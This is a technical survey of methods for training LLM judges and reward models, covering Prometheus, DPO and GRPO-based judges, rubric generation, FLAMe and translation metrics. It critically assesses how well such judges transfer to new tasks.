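Unusually, the scores in this dataset came before the responses. GPT-4 received a score, such as 2, and wrote a response to match it. The dataset therefore has exactly 20,000 examples of each score, whereas the scores of ordinary answers tend to cluster, as HelpSteer2's coherence scores do. However, a response written to deserve a 2 may have more obvious flaws than a 2-scoring response from a model asked for a good answer.

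On 45 rubrics, Prometheus's scores correlated at 0.897 with those of human evaluators, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This is stronger evidence than agreement with GPT-4 would be, because the comparison is with human scores. But GPT-4 also wrote some of the test responses to specification, and a wide, even spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach.

The original Prometheus scores one response at a time. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise judging with user-written criteria. The team trained one copy of an open-weight model to score single responses and another to compare pairs, then merged the two sets of weights into one judge that does both. GPT-4 again wrote the training feedback, so Prometheus 2 is no closer to human annotation than the original.

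### Direct preference optimization

A team can use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a judge that explains its verdicts, without collecting any explanations from annotators. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) describes the procedure for a judge called Con-J. The model judges the same pair of answers many times, writing a new explanation each time. The procedure then pairs every judgement whose verdict matches the preference label with every judgement whose verdict does not. If five of eight judgements match, a single label yields 5 × 3 = 15 training pairs.

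The standard DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j^+ \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+ \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j^- \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^- \mid p)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $j^+$ and $j^-$ are the right and wrong judgements, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to that starting point. The loss has the same form as the one for reward models in the first section. In place of a score, it uses how much more likely each judgement has become since training began.

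If all eight attempts reach the same verdict, they provide no contrasting pair. Con-J therefore also prompts the model with a hint towards the right verdict, and separately with a hint towards the wrong one. This guarantees a pair, but the hinted explanations justify a verdict the model was given, so they may not resemble the reasoning it needs to reach that verdict without a hint.

### Reinforcement learning from matching verdicts

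Reinforcement learning also lets the model write its own explanations, but it scores new judgements throughout training. The simplest objective is to maximize the expected number of correct verdicts:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{V} = V^*)\right]$$

A judgement earns a reward of 1 if the judge's verdict $\hat{V}$ matches the label $V^*$, and 0 otherwise. A common way to train on this reward is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model judges the same item several times and each judgement's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight judgements are right, the average is 0.75. The right judgements then have an advantage of 0.25 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have −0.75 and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

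Developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning judges" such as JudgeLRM, RRM and RM-R1, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict on a comparison. Generating this extra text can take a lot of time. In a speed test in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 took 260 seconds for 100 prompts, while JudgeLRM, which is the same size, took 26.

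Rewarding only the verdict works well in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to guess the answer to a hard problem, but a pairwise judge can be right half the time by guessing. If it prefers the better library answer because that answer is longer, or because it misread the opening hours, it still gets the full reward, and training makes the bad reasoning more likely.

Li and colleagues designed EnGRICH to reduce this problem with human critiques. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each critique into a list of key points. A rubric writer learns to produce such lists for new items, and a verifier learns to check whether the judge's critique covers each point correctly ($m$ points), omits it ($u$) or gets it wrong ($e$). The quality of the critique is

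$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose a critique of the library answer should make three points: the answer gives the booking rule correctly, is wrong about weekends, and leaves out photo identification. A critique that makes the first two points but omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.8. A critique that makes the first two points but wrongly says the answer mentions photo identification scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

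The reward is $1 + \lambda q$ for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Wrong verdicts get no bonus because the model could otherwise be rewarded for plausible critiques that end in the wrong verdict. When every attempt at an item fails, the model is shown which points one of its critiques missed and tries again, without being told the right verdict.

EnGRICH averaged 70.3 with Gemma3-12B and 69.2 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 67.4 and 65.9 for reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. A DPO baseline scored within 0.6 points of verdict-only reinforcement learning on both models, so in these tests the information in the reward mattered more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.

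When the researchers removed the critique bonus for Gemma, average accuracy fell to about 68.2, and the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones, so the exact percentages depend on a prompted judge. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on GPT-5.5, and it suggests that better critiques help the trained judge choose better answers.

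Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques. The preference labels for the rest came from several collections, some labelled by people and others by models or answer keys.

### Learning to write the rubric

EnGRICH uses generated rubrics only during training. Xu and colleagues' system, Rubric-ARM, also uses them when it judges. One 8-billion-parameter model reads the question and writes the criteria, and another of the same size compares two answers against them. One test question was whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. Two other judge models, RRM and JudgeLRM, were misled by a long answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM wrote a rule that the response must address thumb wars directly, then rejected the answer that did not.

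Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on rubrics and judgements written by models. Reinforcement learning then alternates between the judge and the rubric writer. The judge trains first, with the rubric writer fixed. It receives a reward when its verdict matches the label, plus a smaller formatting reward for addressing every criterion. The rubric writer then trains with the judge fixed and receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict.

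Updating the judge and the rubric writer at the same time would make learning unstable, since the judge would face changing rubrics while a changing judge graded the rubric writer. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered the average score from 74.8 to 72.4, probably because a weak judge often reaches the wrong verdict even with a good rubric.

That average of 74.8 covers ten sets of tests. The same base model scored 58.9 when only prompted to write rubrics and judge, and Rubric-RM, an earlier system trained with SFT alone, scored 70.1. But much of the advantage comes from tests of whether a response followed explicit instructions, which suit a checklist. On HelpSteer3's human preferences, Rubric-ARM scored 69.8, while a small prompted commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 70.3 without a rubric and a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 74.8.

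Rubric-ARM's training never requires a person to write or approve a criterion. The datasets for its first stage include UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4. A rubric counts as good if it helps the judge reproduce the label, even if a person would consider its criteria irrelevant.

### Leaving the judge frozen

All of these methods change the judge's weights. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) instead leaves the LLM unchanged and trains a small network to predict individual annotators' scores from its answers. This helps when labels are scarce and annotators use the scale differently, for example when one gives a 3 where another would give a 4.

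The researchers wrote nine questions about conversations between a user and an IT help assistant. Eight covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and the ninth asked about overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. They put each question to the LLM separately and recorded its probability for every possible answer. Those probabilities form a list $\mathbf{x}$, which passes through the network:

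$$\mathbf{z}_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1; \mathbf{x}]\big), \qquad \mathbf{z}_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)[1; \mathbf{z}_1]\big)$$

$$\hat{p}_a(\cdot \mid T, Q_i) = \text{softmax}\big((V_i + V_i^a)[1; \mathbf{z}_2]\big)$$

$T$ is the conversation, $Q_i$ is a question and $a$ is an annotator. The weights $W$ and $V$ are shared by everyone, while $W^a$ and $V^a$ are adjustments for one person. The softmax function turns the final numbers into probabilities for the possible scores. Training maximizes the log-probability of the scores people actually gave:

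$$\sum_{(T,i,a,y)} \log \hat{p}_a(y \mid T, Q_i)$$

The network first learns to predict the answers to all nine questions, then focuses on predicting overall satisfaction. Its prediction is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% to the scores 1 to 4, it predicts 2.8, whereas a judge that outputs only the most likely score would give 3.

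Three people from a pool of 24 scored each of 250 simulated conversations, which left only 741 sets of training scores after quality checks, about 31 per person. The network predicted individual annotators' satisfaction scores with a typical error (root mean square) of under 0.5 points, about half the error of the raw LLM scores. Adjusting the LLM's overall score alone helped but still gave poor predictions. Most of the improvement came from adding the other eight questions, perhaps because they let the network learn that one person cares about citations and another about brevity.

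The method's main weakness is that the network never reads the conversation. If the LLM misses an answer's error about weekends, the network cannot detect it directly. The network also cannot learn a new annotator's habits until that person has scored some conversations. Hashemi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a commercial model, but the method needs only the answer probabilities, which any open-weight model provides.

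### Wang and Lee's judge

Wang and Lee's study is a good test of the simplest approach, SFT on human scores with no explanations. They wrote 97 questions about text from the Singapore Prison Service website, and seven small open-weight models answered each one, giving 679 answers. Each answer has two sets of scores on six criteria, for a total of 8,148 scores, which is very little data for training a language model.

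A model can easily memorize such a small dataset, so Wang and Lee created altered copies of the examples. They reworded the instruction, changed the order of the source text, question and answer, and randomly hid some less important tokens. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B using low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Model | Alpha with human scores |
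|---|---|
| Trained, with altered copies | 0.577 |
| Trained, no copies, stopped early | 0.438 |
| Trained, no copies, full run | 0.430 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, prompted | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.196 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, prompted with examples | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 0.010 |

The top result is probably too high because Wang and Lee made the altered copies before setting aside 10% of the data for testing. Suppose each example has four versions, each with a 10% chance of landing in the test set. For any version in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. The model would have trained on a slightly different version of almost every test answer, along with its scores, so it could get a good result by memorizing them.

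This also undermines the comparison between the trained models. Wang and Lee credit the altered copies with raising alpha from 0.438 to 0.577, but copies in both sets would raise it even if the model learned nothing about judging from them. The runs without copies avoid that leak, so 0.438 is the better estimate, though it may still be too high. Each question has seven answers and each answer has two sets of scores, so a random split would still put the same questions, and often the same answers, on both sides.

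A fairer test would set aside about ten questions, with all 70 of their answers, before making any copies. The result would be imprecise with so few questions, but Wang and Lee could repeat the process with different questions held out each time.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 0.23 over the best commercial model, but the results give 0.577 − 0.246 = 0.331. The smaller number may be left over from an earlier draft. It is closer to the gap for the run without copies, 0.438 − 0.246 = 0.192, though this may be a coincidence.

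The commercial models may also have been at a disadvantage. If they received the same instruction as the trained model, they had to infer what each score meant, whereas the trained model learned from thousands of scores. Oddly, adding examples and automatically optimizing the prompt reduced GPT-4o's alpha from 0.196 to 0.010. A prompt with the full anchors and a few carefully chosen examples might have done much better.

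A second experiment supports the general finding. On GoEmotions, a public dataset in which people labelled the emotions in online comments, the best run without altered copies was 79% accurate, compared with 52% for the best prompted GPT model. Sorting comments by emotion is simpler than scoring answers on six criteria, but both depend on where particular people set the boundaries between labels, and a small model learned those boundaries from their annotations.

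Safety testing can use a simpler rubric and more human labels. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models comply with unsafe requests, so its judge makes only one yes-or-no decision about each response. The researchers collected more than 7,000 human labels and used part of them to fine-tune open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. Wang and Lee, by comparison, wanted six graded judgements from a tenth as many answers. The fine-tuned *SORRY-Bench* judges were as accurate as prompted judges on the scale of GPT-4 and used less computing power. With one well-defined question and thousands of labels, a small judge can plausibly replace a much larger one.

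## Does a judge trained on one task work on another?

A judge trained on one dataset usually does worse on a different task, sometimes because its judgement fails and sometimes only because it can't handle a new format. Training on many kinds of human judgement reduces the problem, but in the most recent comparisons the best prompted models still beat open trained judges on most tests.

### The early judges on each other's tests

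The best-known evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran each of the four early judges on the others' tests. They published the final version of their paper in July 2025, but the judges date from 2023 and have 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The first three columns show the percentage of verdicts that match the label, and the last shows the correlation with the label.

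| Judge | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) | Auto-J's test (human labels) | Prometheus's test (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
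| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

JudgeLM scores 68.2% on PandaLM's test, less than a point below the 69.0% that PandaLM itself reaches after training for that test. JudgeLM scores 82.4% on its own test, but the drop is probably partly due to PandaLM's test being harder, since GPT-4 also does worse on it. The comparison with Auto-J shows JudgeLM's advantage on its own test more clearly. JudgeLM beats Auto-J by 4.6 points there but trails it by 4.0 on PandaLM's test.

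GPT-4's 84.2% on JudgeLM's test partly measures its agreement with itself, because GPT-4 supplied the labels. The two tests with human labels are fairer, and GPT-4 still comes first on both, but only three or four points ahead of Auto-J. GPT-4 gained little from supplying the labels on Prometheus's test. It wrote the responses to match preset scores, and Prometheus had learned in training to recognize those scores.

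Auto-J transferred best between the pairwise tests, and it is the only one of the four judges that Huang and colleagues list with human labels. Its lead isn't good evidence that human labels help, since human preferences were used only to filter GPT-4's verdicts. Auto-J is also almost twice the size of JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B, and its training covered a wide range of tasks and both pairwise and pointwise judging. Any of these differences could explain the result.

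Prometheus learned to score one response at a time, and much of its apparent bad judgement when comparing two came from an inability to handle that format. When Huang and colleagues asked it to pick the better of two responses, it matched 24.6% of JudgeLM's labels. When they had it score each response separately and compared the scores, it matched 54.2%. On Auto-J's test, the same change took it from 16.2% to 47.8%, ahead of both JudgeLM and PandaLM.

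Its successor, Prometheus 2, has a similar weakness. It accepts new criteria, but apparently only in the layout used in its training. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 prompted models and five specialised ones on detecting harmful or incorrect text. Prometheus 2 gave unexpected results with every custom prompt they tried, so they went back to its developers' prompt.

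Huang and colleagues also tested the four judges, all trained on single exchanges, on multi-turn conversations from MT-bench. The judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. People agree with each other only 63% of the time on MT-bench when ties count, so a score near 100% shouldn't be expected. The gap of at least 11 points between the judges and GPT-4 is still large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the longer conversations, because the questions and the models that answered them were also new.

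### Polished answers to the wrong question

If the better answers in a judge's own test usually look better too, the judge can do well just by preferring answers that look good. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a test called LLMBar to detect this. Each of its 419 pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't, and in the 319 adversarial pairs the wrong answer tends to look better.

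Suppose the instruction is "Explain how to book a place in the reading room." To make a pair of answers, the researchers would look for a similar instruction, such as "Describe the reading room's collection." A weaker model answers the first instruction, perhaps in one clumsy but correct sentence. A stronger writer answers the second with three elegant paragraphs about rare maps. The judge sees both answers with only the first instruction, and should pick the weaker model's answer because it explains how to book.

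The researchers then had four evaluators based on ChatGPT judge each adversarial pair in both orders, and dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and fixed or removed any without a clearly better answer. On a sample of 80 pairs from the whole test, two experts who hadn't written them agreed 94% of the time.

Huang and colleagues ran the four judges on LLMBar, where guessing scores 50%.

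| Subset | Source of the wrong answer | Pairs | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Existing preference datasets | 100 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | A stronger writer answering a similar instruction | 134 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | ChatGPT answering a variant written by GPT-4 | 92 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 76.6 |
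| GPTOut | GPT-4, asked for a good-looking but unhelpful answer | 47 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Manual | The researchers | 46 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 75.0 |

All four judges are below chance on every adversarial subset. A score of 20% is worse than ignorance, since it means that the judge picks the wrong answer four times out of five. (The GPT-4 figures are identical to those that Zeng and colleagues had published for an earlier version of GPT-4, so Huang and colleagues may have reused them under the wrong version name.)

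Huang and colleagues attribute the judges' low scores to their training, but this test can't establish that. ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B-Chat, used with prompting alone and no judge training, also scored around or below chance on the adversarial pairs. ChatGPT was bound to score low because the filter kept the pairs it got wrong. PandaLM may have scored low for a related reason, as its training labels came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Showing that training lowered the scores would require LLMBar results for the same small models before judge training.

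Zeng and colleagues compared human and model labels by testing two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project, one trained on people's preferences and the other on preferences from LLMs. Averaged over the adversarial subsets, the model trained on human labels scored 38.0% and the other scored 31.1%. Most of the difference came from the Neighbor pairs (38.1% against 17.9%), and the model trained on LLM labels did better on GPTOut. Human labels seem to have helped, but both models averaged below 50%.

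Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's adversarial average from 73.1% to 80.8% by adding a few general rules to its prompt, such as putting faithful execution of the instruction first. When they kept the rules but also asked it to reason before answering, the average fell to 76.6%, because the written reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

### New instructions often have little effect

Users could fix some of these problems themselves if a trained judge still followed instructions. Huang and colleagues tested whether judges do by asking them to assess one specific quality, using HaluEval for factual accuracy, ToxicChat for toxicity and SALAD-Bench for safety. They compared each judge's original prompt with one adapted to that quality.

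| Test | Auto-J, original prompt | Auto-J, adapted prompt | Prometheus, original prompt | Prometheus, adapted prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 59.6 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 47.9 | 72.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.5 | 53.1 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 72.0 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat | 87.7 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| SALAD-Bench | 71.8 | 86.9 | – | – | 98.8 |

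The adapted prompt made no useful difference on the first four tests, and Prometheus did slightly worse with it on all four. This is more surprising for Prometheus, which trained with a rubric in its input, than for Auto-J, which did not. Huang and colleagues also helped the trained judges on these tests by searching for the cut-off that best turned the judges' scores into a yes or no.

They conclude that both judges have lost the general ability to understand instructions. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with that, because the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points on SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two answers. Auto-J was trained to pick between two answers, so it may be able to use a new criterion when the rest of the request is familiar.

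Standard prompting techniques didn't help the trained judges either. When Huang and colleagues prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both still produced their usual output. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt cut its accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-3.5 gained 5.6 points on that test from reasoning first and 6.3 from examples. But examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the problem isn't limited to trained judges.

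### Are trained judges just classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", a program that sorts one kind of input into fixed categories and can do little else. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts as text. The second was Vicuna with its text output replaced by a layer that returns only a class or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a classifier about one-twentieth the size of Vicuna.

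On JudgeLM's test, DeBERTa reached 81.3%, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM itself. On PandaLM's test it reached 72.3%, higher than PandaLM itself. On Prometheus's test its correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus. It did badly only on Auto-J's test (31.7%, compared with 53.6% for Auto-J), probably because many of the items there exceed DeBERTa's 512-token limit. The three new models also made similar predictions. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or above, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

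This shows that a judge doesn't need to be good at writing to do well on a test that resembles its training data. It is weaker evidence about whether the judge can do other tasks, because models trained on the same labels tend to agree on similar items, whatever their other abilities. A better experiment would run the DeBERTa classifiers on all the tests from other datasets and check whether they fail where the judges do. Huang and colleagues report only one such result, on LLMBar, where DeBERTa beat the best of the four judges on every adversarial subset, by 2 to 16 points. They suggest that a model trained to produce fluent text may also learn to prefer it.

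Calling these judges classifiers still seems too strong. JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM on PandaLM's human labels, Auto-J responded to a safety prompt, and Prometheus's scores were useful for comparing answers even though it couldn't compare them directly. The evidence fits the narrower claim that a model fine-tuned with one prompt template on one kind of judgement becomes unreliable when either changes. If the cause is narrow training data, training on more varied data should help.

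### Training on a hundred tasks

Google's FLAMe is the largest test of this idea with human labels. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gathered 5.3 million judgements from public datasets covering 102 tasks, including choosing between chatbot answers, rating summaries, checking claims against a source and spotting unsafe responses. The researchers wrote instructions for each task based on those given to the original annotators, and asked the datasets' creators about anything unclear. Writing the instructions took three to four hours per dataset.

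The paper describes all of this as human evaluation, which slightly overstates the human role. For code, each training pair consists of a correct program and a buggy one, and the label comes from the code's history or its tests rather than from a human rater. The model was also trained on less of the collection than its reported size implies. Training ran for 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each, or 960,000 examples in total, and a cap on each task kept the largest datasets from dominating.

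Vu and colleagues started with PaLM-2-24B, a Google model that already followed instructions but had no judge training. They also tested this original model, so we can see what the training changed, which Huang and colleagues' study doesn't allow. These are the eleven benchmarks they held out of training.

| Benchmark | PaLM-2-24B | FLAMe-24B | GPT-4 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 62.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
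| LLM-AggreFact (claims against sources) | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| SummFeedback (rating summaries) | 13.3 | 48.0 | 46.5 |
| AlpacaFarm (general preferences) | 52.3 | 58.2 | 49.6 |
| RankGen (continuing a text) | 58.2 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| ContrSearch (continuing a text) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
| CoPoet (poems) | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 85.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| Dipper (paraphrases) | 48.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 |
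| LitTrans (literary translation) | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| LFQAEval (long answers) | 70.3 | 74.2 | 77.0 |

Training improved nine of the eleven results and barely changed the other two. The average rose from 55.3 to 67.3, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4. This is strong evidence that a judge can still generalize after fine-tuning.

FLAMe-24B alone beats every prompted model on four of the eleven held-out benchmarks. The paper's headline figure of 8 of 12 benchmarks is higher because it takes the best of three versions of FLAMe on each benchmark and includes HelpSteer, which was in the training data. Many of the differences on individual benchmarks are too small to mean much, since most tasks have at most 256 test items, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way.

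Some of the held-out benchmarks are close to the training data. For example, the training set included pairwise comparisons from the same dataset as SummFeedback, so only the ratings of single summaries were new. FLAMe also trained on a dozen or more datasets about factual support, so its gain on LLM-AggreFact didn't require much generalization. It gained nothing on poems and paraphrases, which look less like the training tasks. Text continuation is an exception, with a 24-point gain on ContrSearch.

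FLAMe also handles polished wrong answers better than the four early judges. On Chat Hard, a RewardBench category drawn mostly from LLMBar, FLAMe scored 66.2%, up from 61.2% before training, and GPT-4 scored 74.3%. The four early judges averaged between 30% and 36% on the whole of LLMBar. FLAMe is larger than any of them and started from a better model, so its broader training can't explain the whole gap. Prometheus 2, which learned from GPT-4's feedback, scored 47.1% on Chat Hard, while Mixtral-8×7B, the general-purpose model it was built from, scored 64.0% with prompting alone.

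On a separate test of judges' biases, Vu and colleagues report an average bias of 0.13 for FLAMe and 0.31 for an older GPT-4, where lower is better. They say FLAMe matches or beats GPT-4 on all six biases, but they report bias scores of 0.18 for FLAMe and 0.00 for GPT-4 when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred one answer.

Tuning a judge for one benchmark can make it worse on another. Vu and colleagues trained FLAMe for 50 more steps, about 400 examples, on four of its existing datasets to improve its RewardBench score. That score rose from 86.0 to 87.8, but its ContrSearch score fell from 69.9 to 57.5, which wiped out half the gain from the original training.

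FLAMe is not an open judge. Vu and colleagues promised to publish the data collection but not the weights, and FLAMe is built on PaLM 2, a proprietary model. An outside team could train an open-weight model the same way, although the result might differ.

### Translation metrics in a new domain

FLAMe mixes many kinds of label, so the closest test of training on rubric-based human scores comes from machine translation, where researchers have trained automatic metrics on such scores for years. These metrics are smaller than LLM judges and return only a number, but the same problem arises when they score a different kind of text from the one they were trained on.

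The rubric is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The annotator highlights each error in a translation, up to five per segment, and assigns it a category and a severity. Categories include accuracy (a mistranslation or an omission), fluency, terminology and local conventions such as date formats. A minor error is one that readers can easily correct for themselves, a major error makes the text harder to understand or use, and a critical error, such as turning "the highest temperature setting" into "the lowest", makes it unusable. A formula, rather than the annotator, then computes the overall score, with larger penalties for worse errors.

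Most MQM labels come from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which uses text from news, social media, online shopping and customer conversations. For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 labels for biomedical abstracts in 11 language directions. The 46 annotators were professional linguists with experience of medical text, and each first had to pass a quiz on the rubric.

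The researchers measured each metric with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of translations that the metric and the annotators put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.25 means that they agree on 62.5% of pairs.

| Metric | Judge training | WMT text | Biomedical text |
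|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (2021), MQM version | Human scores, then MQM labels | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET (2021), general version | Human scores | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| BLEURT | Human scores | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| GEMBA | None (a prompted LLM) | 0.280 | 0.159 |
| BERTScore | None (compares word embeddings) | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| Prism, without a reference | None (uses a paraphrasing model) | 0.121 | 0.267 |
| BLEU | None (counts shared words) | 0.134 | 0.213 |

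Results on the two sets can't be compared directly, because the translations differ. In the biomedical set, 72% of segments have no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT set, and equally good translations are hard to rank. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over simple metrics that count matching words or characters, assuming that the simple ones work equally well in any domain. On average, the trained metrics' lead shrank from about 0.14 on WMT text to about 0.05 on biomedical text. The average lead of BERTScore and two versions of Prism, which were not trained on human scores, grew from about 0.04 to about 0.08, but all of that growth came from the version of Prism that works without a reference translation, and BERTScore's lead shrank slightly.

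The trained metrics lost much of their lead on biomedical text, but a version of COMET was still the best metric there. GEMBA, which only prompts a commercial LLM, lost more than the average trained metric. That drop suggests that translations of biomedical text, or those in this dataset, are harder to judge even for a metric that wasn't fine-tuned on WMT scores, though Zouhar and colleagues couldn't check what the LLM had trained on.

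The MQM version of COMET was better than the general version on familiar text and worse on biomedical text, but the researchers' own training runs don't support the conclusion that the detailed rubric made the metric more specialized. After one pass over the general scores, adding a pass over the MQM labels raised the WMT result from 0.324 to 0.333 and lowered the biomedical result only from 0.282 to 0.280. COMET was weak on biomedical text from the start, and its scores there didn't drop sharply as training went on, so it hadn't learned the skill and then forgotten it.

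Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET's underlying language model extra training on biomedical text. This improved BERTScore, which uses the same model, but not COMET, so COMET's problem wasn't simply a lack of medical vocabulary.

Adding human labels from the new domain helped. In three language directions, adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to COMET's training raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first thousand provided more than 60% of the gain. This is probably the study's most useful result for a team moving a judge to a new domain, although it comes from one metric and one domain.

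An earlier study, *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023), looks more favourable to training. It fine-tuned Prism on human judgements and found that the metric became more accurate on an unseen test set spanning several languages and domains. The two findings are compatible because human labels can improve a metric overall while helping it most on text similar to the text people labelled.

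### Newer open judges against prompted models

Both the prompted models and the trained judges in these studies are old. In a more recent comparison, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two open judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples. Like FLAMe, FARE was trained on several formats, including comparing two answers, rating one answer and finding the faulty step in a solution. About 1.4 million examples come from existing datasets labeled by people or other AI models. The labels for the rest come from answer keys or from errors that the researchers inserted on purpose.

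The larger judge, FARE-20B, started from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table compares FARE-20B with three prompted models: gpt-oss-20B itself, a larger version of gpt-oss, and GPT-5.

| Test | Task | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | Pick the correct answer | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
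| RM-Bench | Pick the better answer despite its style | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| When2Call | Judge the use of software tools | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench | Find errors in steps of a maths solution | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Check an answer against a reference | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |

Judge training helped on every test, as it did on most of FLAMe's. The biggest gains were 15 points in tool use and 10 in step-by-step maths. Xu and colleagues had made training data specifically for tool use, and all their step-level examples were in maths. FARE matches or slightly beats GPT-5 on those two tests. On JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, it trails GPT-5 by more than 20 points, and prompting the larger open-weight model works better than the trained judge.

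These are also fairly easy tests of transfer, because FARE was trained on each type of task. The questions are new, though, and Singh and colleagues found that trained judges lose some accuracy when only the questions are new. Transfer was harder for other open judges in the comparison. RM-R1-32B, which reasons before giving a verdict, scored 54.3 on JudgeBench but only 23.9 on When2Call. Both figures are consistent accuracy, so guessing would score 25.

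GPT-5's lead on the reasoning tests also depends on the kind of label. Those questions have correct answers, so a model that can solve them has an advantage as a judge. That advantage is smaller when the label reflects how particular people choose between a 0 and a −1 for completeness. In Wang and Lee's study, which used such labels, the small trained judge beat every prompted GPT model, though on answers very similar to its training data. No study here compared an open judge trained on one group's graded rubric scores with a current frontier model on a different rubric.

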